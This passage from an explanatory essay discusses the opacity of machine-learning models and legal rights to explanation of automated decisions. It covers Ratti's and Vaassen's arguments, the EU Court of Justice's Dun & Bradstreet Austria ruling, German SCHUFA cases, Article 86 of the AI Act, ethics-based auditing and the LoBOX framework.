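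In Ratti's version, a method meets the tracking condition if it responds to the standards of its field, and the tracing condition if scientists can follow how it reached its result. Both conditions come in degrees. Biologists who copy DNA with the polymerase chain reaction can compare each step with accepted benchmarks and explain how they got the result. A network that recognises cancer from irrelevant marks on an image fails the tracking condition because it isn't responding to anything medical.

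Ratti argues that opacity reduces control only for some purposes. Cancer biologists who want to explain a tumour need to know how its parts interact, and a model with thousands of features will not give them a usable explanation. If they only want to sort tumours into molecular types, they can compare the model's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements.

People also make many of the decisions that shape a model, including how to measure its success. One common score combines precision *P*, the share of flagged samples that really are tumours, with recall *R*, the share of tumours that the model flags:

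$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2P+R}$$

Researchers choose the value of *β*. A value above 1 gives more weight to finding every tumour, and a value below 1 gives more weight to avoiding false alarms. In an example with two invented models, that choice determines which one is rated better.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Score with *β* = 0.5 | Score with *β* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
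| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

A researcher who picks model B can explain why missed tumours matter more than false alarms. This gives the researcher real but limited control, since they may still not know what in a sample made the model flag it. Ratti's version of tracing also leaves out the moral half of the original. Scientists can understand a method well without any of them accepting responsibility for the patients its results affect.

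Ratti thinks that researchers control their machine-learning tools but that the tools also shape their research. Molecular biologists have traditionally wanted to explain mechanisms, but machine-learning models are better at prediction and classification. A laboratory that adopts these models may check the results closely and still find that the models have changed which questions it tries to answer.

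## Explanation duties in law and audits

A laboratory can decide how much control to keep over its models, but a refused loan applicant depends on what others have a duty to tell her. Philosophers and courts have both tried to work out what that duty should be.

### Why anyone is owed an explanation

Most arguments for explaining decisions rely on a further benefit, such as catching errors or exposing bias. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, looks for a reason that would hold even without errors or bias. In the paper's example, every application for a government job goes through a program called GOV-1. It picks better candidates than any team of people or rival program, the public trusts it, the government answers for its mistakes, and rejected applicants can ask for another system to reconsider them. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire,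 so a student who wants a government job can't tell whether to work for higher grades, study abroad or keep a role in the student union.

Vaassen argues that this ignorance undermines the student's autonomy, the ability to shape one's life according to one's own goals, and makes the student less responsible for failing to qualify. The student needs to know the robust patterns in the model's decisions, for instance that applicants without a degree almost never succeed. Nobody has to read the model's weights to provide this. A full list of the nodes that an application activated would be accurate but would not help the student.

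Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* bases the right on people's need to plan within institutions that have power over them and to correct those institutions' mistakes. Planning and correction call for different explanations. Someone planning an application needs to know beforehand about things she can change. Someone whose file contains another person's debts needs to be told about them after the refusal, even though she could not have removed them by changing her behaviour. Vaassen's argument mainly supports explanations for planning, so it must be combined with Vredenburgh's point about mistakes to cover the second case.

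One objection is that human decisions are opaque too. As Vaassen reports, Zerilli and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that people accept the decisions of judges and committees without knowing how their brains work, so it may be unfair to demand more of a machine. Vaassen replies that autonomy requires only coarse reasons from people and machines alike, such as unconvincing references, and that committees already give these. A committee that never revealed its criteria would obstruct the student just as much as GOV-1 does.

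This answers the charge of a double standard, but it supports a wider right than European law provides, since the law's explanation duties apply only when a machine played a part in the decision. It also sets a fairly low standard for explanations. Vaassen mentions hiring committees whose implicit bias leads them to mark down foreign-sounding names, and such a committee could sincerely attribute a rejection to the candidate's references.

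When Vaassen wrote, European law seemed to offer applicants little help. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but several scholars thought this did not give them a right to have an individual decision explained. A dispute over a mobile phone contract later settled the question.

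### A contract for ten euros a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a customer identified only as CK. A mobile phone company refused to sign or extend a contract with her that would have cost 10 euros a month, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit ratings, had found her finances insufficient. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment to her. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect.

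The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, the Austrian Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company, finding that CK could not understand her score from this information. The decision was final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, rejected CK's request on the ground that the company had already said enough, although the company had added nothing since the ruling.

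CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna noticed something odd. The information Dun & Bradstreet had sent her showed very good credit standing, whereas the profile behind the refusal rated her unable to afford 10 euros a month. The judges appointed an expert to work out what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
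- the mathematical formula;
- the value that the company gave her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as a range of ages.

A post on the SAFE Finance Blog points out that the formula describes how the model treats everybody, while the values describe CK, and the data and intervals show how the company turned facts about her into inputs.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the answers against other people's scores. According to the opinion of the Court of Justice's adviser, Richard de la Tour (2024), in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, this meant giving her at least 25 comparable profiles without anonymisation, which would have exposed those people's finances. The Vienna judges asked the Court how much of all this she could demand.

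### What the company has to tell her

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The court reasoned that people must understand the reasons for a decision to effectively use their GDPR rights to contest certain automated decisions and express their point of view. The company must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used.

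Sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court also held that a complicated process does not excuse a company from explaining it. The ruling fits Humphreys's idea that opacity is relative to a person, since CK might learn nothing from a formula that gives a developer everything relevant.

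Suppose a credit agency gives a 29-year-old customer 10 points for her age, 8 for her address and 24 for her payment history. Her total is 42, and the phone company requires 50. People aged 30 to 44 get 18 points for age. The agency could explain the result to her in several ways.

| What the agency sends | Would it satisfy the Court? |
|---|---|
| The statistical formula from which it derived the points | No, if she would need technical training to follow it |
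| A record of every step in the calculation | No, because it is not concise |
| "We gave your data equal weighting" | No, because it does not explain her result |
| "We used your age, address and payment history, and your age and address gave you few points" | Probably, if it is true and clear |
| "If you had been 30, you would have passed" | Possibly, if a national court finds it transparent and intelligible enough |

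A company can no longer withhold an explanation just because it thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The ruling overrode an Austrian provision that had generally denied access in such cases. The authority or court has a role similar to that of the independent auditors Watson and Floridi proposed for disputes over secret code, except that it can order disclosure.

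Richard de la Tour, the Court's adviser, wanted customers to receive enough information to verify that the method really led to the result, and suggested anonymised examples of similar cases. The Court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain the discrepancy in CK's case, but did not generally require that customers be able to test an explanation themselves. This omission is serious because a short, clear explanation can still be false. CK noticed a problem only because her explanation contradicted the refusal.

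### The remark about changed data

The last row of the table comes from a single paragraph of the judgment. The Court of Justice of the European Union said the Vienna judges could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation closely resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017.

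Wachter and colleagues, however, search for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. The Court does not mention a smallest change, a measure of distance or whether the customer could make the change. An agency could comply with the Court's remark by showing how the score changes as each item varies, including variations too small to reverse the refusal. A counterfactual alone could also fall short of the rest of the judgment, because the Court wants the customer to understand which data the agency used. "If you had been 30, you would have passed" doesn't show her that the agency used her address.

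Telling a person that the agency would have decided differently if she were older is useful even though she can't change her age, because she can ask whether the agency may lawfully consider it.

The judgment cites no scholarship, so it gives no direct evidence that the philosophers influenced the judges. Its account of the form an explanation should take relies on the text of the GDPR, earlier cases, the adviser's opinion and guidelines that European data protection regulators adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Lawyers in the case could still easily have known the proposal by Wachter and colleagues, who wrote it with the GDPR in mind.

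Richard de la Tour's opinion cites academic work, including nine publications in one footnote on the right to an explanation. One of them, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, argues that the GDPR contains no right to have automated decisions explained, but he reached the opposite conclusion. His opinion neither cites the paper on counterfactuals nor contains the remark about changed data. That remark may have come from the submissions of the parties or governments, or from the judges themselves. The two documents therefore provide no evidence that the counterfactual proposal influenced the ruling.

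### German courts since the ruling

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union about the judgment, states that the Court does not decide the underlying dispute. National judges have to apply its interpretation, and German courts have reached different results. In cases published in the law reports in 2025, one Bavarian court ordered a credit agency to explain which data had affected a score and how heavily each was weighted. Another dismissed a similar claim, finding that there had been no automated decision and that the agency could keep its algorithm secret.

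The Administrative Court of Wiesbaden gave the ruling its fullest application on 19 November 2025. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the case began in 2018, when a woman applied to TeamBank for a loan of 5,000 euros. SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, sent the bank a score of 85.96 per cent, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". The bank refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of her missing a payment. SCHUFA answered her questions with standard information about the kinds of data it used, and in 2020 the regional data protection authority decided that this was enough.

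The Wiesbaden judges disagreed and required SCHUFA to rank the factors by their influence on her score, say how changes to individual items would alter it, and explain why those items helped to predict repayment. SCHUFA could keep its formula and comparison groups secret. According to a summary published by the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland, abstract or general information was not enough, and the authority had to act against SCHUFA but could choose how. The parties could still appeal.

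This order gives an applicant much more information than the single change in a counterfactual letter. But "most influential" can be ambiguous in a ranking. In the example of the 29-year-old, payment history contributed the most points, while changing the age band was the easiest way to pass. SCHUFA would have to state which sense it meant.

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, took up the subject in October 2026. It sent four cases about SCHUFA's explanations back to Dresden for a new hearing, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). Nicolas's *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026) reports that people can demand details of the calculation if a company's decision about a contract depended decisively on the score. Nicolas called this a decision in favour of the data collectors. The rulings also specify what people must set out when they request these details, according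 to Schebitz's *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (2026).

The test follows a December 2023 judgment of the Court of Justice, which counted a credit score as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. Without that judgment, a credit agency could say that it only calculated a number, while the phone company or bank made the decision. But the test can be hard for applicants to use, because they rarely know how much a score counted. TeamBank told the authority that the score was only one factor among many. The Wiesbaden judges concluded that TeamBank relied strongly on the score, because the bank requested it for every application and had a special version made for this type of loan.

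The test also disadvantages people who want to plan ahead. Someone who has not yet applied anywhere has not been refused, so they cannot point to a company whose reliance on the score could support their request. Vaassen's student would face the same problem, since the student needs GOV-1's criteria years before applying. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), by the lawyer Hubrig (2026), makes a related complaint and warns that the rulings set a dangerous course.

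### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes its own right to an explanation in Article 86. Vaassen had criticised the 2021 proposal for requiring transparency only towards the organisations that use AI, not towards the people their decisions affect. The final Act partly meets that criticism.

| | GDPR | Article 86 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions with such effects that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, and that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
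| Whom to ask | The organisation responsible for processing the data | The organisation that uses the system and takes the decision |
| What to ask for | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

The Act lists the high-risk systems in Annex III. They include systems for credit scoring, recruitment, education, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. The right does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, and the credit category excludes fraud detection systems.

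Article 86 mainly helps people when a human took part in the decision about them. If a loan officer reads the application and really weighs the score against other facts, the GDPR's right may not apply, because the decision is not solely automated. Article 86 can still apply, but only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so someone in CK's position would normally use the GDPR.

Article 86 may also produce a less informative explanation. A phone company could tell a customer that it obtained a score of 42 from an agency and requires 50. That describes the score's role and arguably the main element of the decision, but not how the agency reached 42, which the phone company may not know. The GDPR is more useful here because the customer can ask the agency how it reached the score.

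It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The original Act set its start date as 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 later moved most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027. Those duties are in Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk is also in Chapter III. If the postponement includes that rule, no system in Annex III legally counts as high-risk yet, and Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027. Until a court or the European Commission settles this, an applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

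### Auditing the organisation

Rights to an explanation depend on individuals who are willing to complain, and CK had to persist for years. An audit can examine a system before anyone complains. Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi, who also helped formulate the principle of explicability, have developed *ethics-based auditing*, a structured process for assessing whether an organisation's behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. An auditor may ask for the reasoning behind a system's decisions, review its code or measure its effects on people. A program such as BRIO could help measure a credit model's effects.

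In 2022 Floridi and colleagues published capAI, a procedure for checking AI systems against the AI Act, which was then still a draft. It produces three documents:

1. **An internal review protocol** follows the system through design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. For a credit model, the bank would record who set its purpose, where the training data came from, how it performed for different groups, who watches for changes in its behaviour and what happens to the data when the bank replaces it.
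2. **A summary datasheet** gives the information that a public EU database of high-risk systems requires.
3. **An external scorecard**, which is optional, tells customers and the public about the system's purpose, values, data and governance.

The protocol could help with several kinds of opacity that explanation methods do not address. A bank that followed it would know which version of the model was used to refuse an applicant in March and who had approved that version. But the bank keeps the protocol private, and an organisation that assesses itself has an incentive to do so too favourably. The procedure also needs updating to match the Act as finally adopted.

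Over 12 months, Mökander and Floridi observed AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit. The pharmaceutical company had published its own principles for ethical AI in 2020. Outside auditors examined how the company governed its use of AI, as well as particular projects.

The company's hardest problems had little to do with opaque models. It had to decide which of its many programs counted as AI and so fell within the audit. Its units worked fairly independently, so it was hard to apply the same standard everywhere. Managers had to explain the new requirements to staff and persuade them to change how they worked. The company also had difficulty measuring whether any of this improved outcomes.

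The company made changes in this period, including guidance for developers and an internal service that advised them. These were part of a wider programme, so they cannot be attributed to the audit, and the study does not show that any patient or employee received a better decision. AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctoral research, which is a reason for someone else to do a second study. The findings are still believable because they are not especially favourable to the method. They suggest that a company planning an audit should list its AI systems and their owners before buying explanation software.

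Vaassen argues that letting outside auditors inspect secret algorithms, as some have proposed, could not replace an explanation to the person affected. The auditors could support a complaint about bias, but an applicant would still not know what to do differently next time.

### Governing the opacity that remains

Some authors accept that parts of a system will stay opaque and try to design institutions that account for this. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (Herrera and Calderón, 2025) presents a three-stage version of this approach called LoBOX, short for "Lack of Belief: Opacity & eXplainability".

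1. **Reduce accidental opacity**, which comes from things like poor documentation, confusing screens and secrecy.
2. **Set bounds on the opacity that complexity makes unavoidable.** An organisation uses tools such as LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals, and specifies where people may and may not use the model.
3. **Delegate trust to institutions**, through outside audits, human oversight and ways for people to contest decisions.

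Developers and auditors get technical explanations to help them find faults, and the people affected get plain reasons and instructions for appealing. If audits or complaints reveal a problem, the organisation returns to an earlier stage or redesigns the model.

In one illustration, a group of banks shares a loan model. Explanations for similar applicants vary widely, customers can't use them, and the model refuses disadvantaged groups more often for reasons nobody can trace to a single variable. The regulator therefore requires the banks to publish differences in approval rates, submit to regular audits, give applicants an ombudsperson and have the model recertified after changes. These measures are sensible, and publishing the differences in approval rates could reveal discrimination that no single explanation would show.

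The proposal is weaker where it lets institutions make up for missing explanations. In the loan example, Herrera and Calderón write that contestability, fair procedure and human oversight replace transparency. In the EU, a bank that refuses loans automatically could not use that defence, because the Court of Justice has ruled that complexity does not remove the duty to explain. An ombudsperson who cannot find out why the model refused someone would have little basis for reviewing the refusal. And if LIME and SHAP give inconsistent explanations, using them as checkpoints may create unjustified confidence.

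Herrera and Calderón cite Vaassen to support the view that what matters is whether people can challenge decisions. But Vaassen invented GOV-1 to show that opacity can do harm even when people can challenge the results. LoBOX also refers to some articles of the AI Act by their numbers in earlier drafts, so a compliance team would need to check each reference before using it.

The three illustrations are imaginary, and the paper reports no trial. Herrera and Calderón describe LoBOX as a conceptual proposal that is "not yet fully operationalized" and leave case studies to future work. A bank could test the first stage cheaply by rewriting the refusal letters for half of its rejected applicants and comparing how many errors each group found in their records.

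### How many decisions changed

The court cases show that explanation duties can force companies to answer, but they provide much less evidence about whether the answers help. The Court of Justice did not order the phone company to give CK a contract, the Wiesbaden judges did not order TeamBank to lend, and the Federal Court of Justice sent its four cases back. Logan reports in *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* that a man in Bremen won a case against SCHUFA after complaining that its automatic score had put him at a disadvantage. But a ruling against a credit agency does not by itself make a lender or landlord reverse a refusal.

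The largest change so far may be to the score itself. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA announced a new score in April 2025 that uses twelve criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors. The points for each criterion are published, so people can calculate their own score. PwC Legal says that SCHUFA has also opened free online accounts where people can see their data and score, and that the reforms address concerns that grew after the European rulings. SCHUFA holds records on almost 68 million people, so the reforms could help far more of them than lawsuits will. The new score also lets people learn the criteria before applying, which Vaassen's student could not do.

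SCHUFA achieved this by replacing a complicated model with a simple one, as Rudin had recommended for important decisions, rather than by explaining the old one better. A score can still be wrong if the agency has someone else's debts on file, but public points make such a mistake easier to notice.

These rulings and reforms and the AstraZeneca study don't include figures on how many refusals were reversed because of an explanation, so the success rate of explanation duties remains unknown. Regulators could measure it by requiring credit agencies to report how many people asked for an explanation, how many found an error and how many scores changed as a result. Lenders would have to report the number of reversed refusals, because an agency that corrects a score may never learn whether the applicant got the loan.
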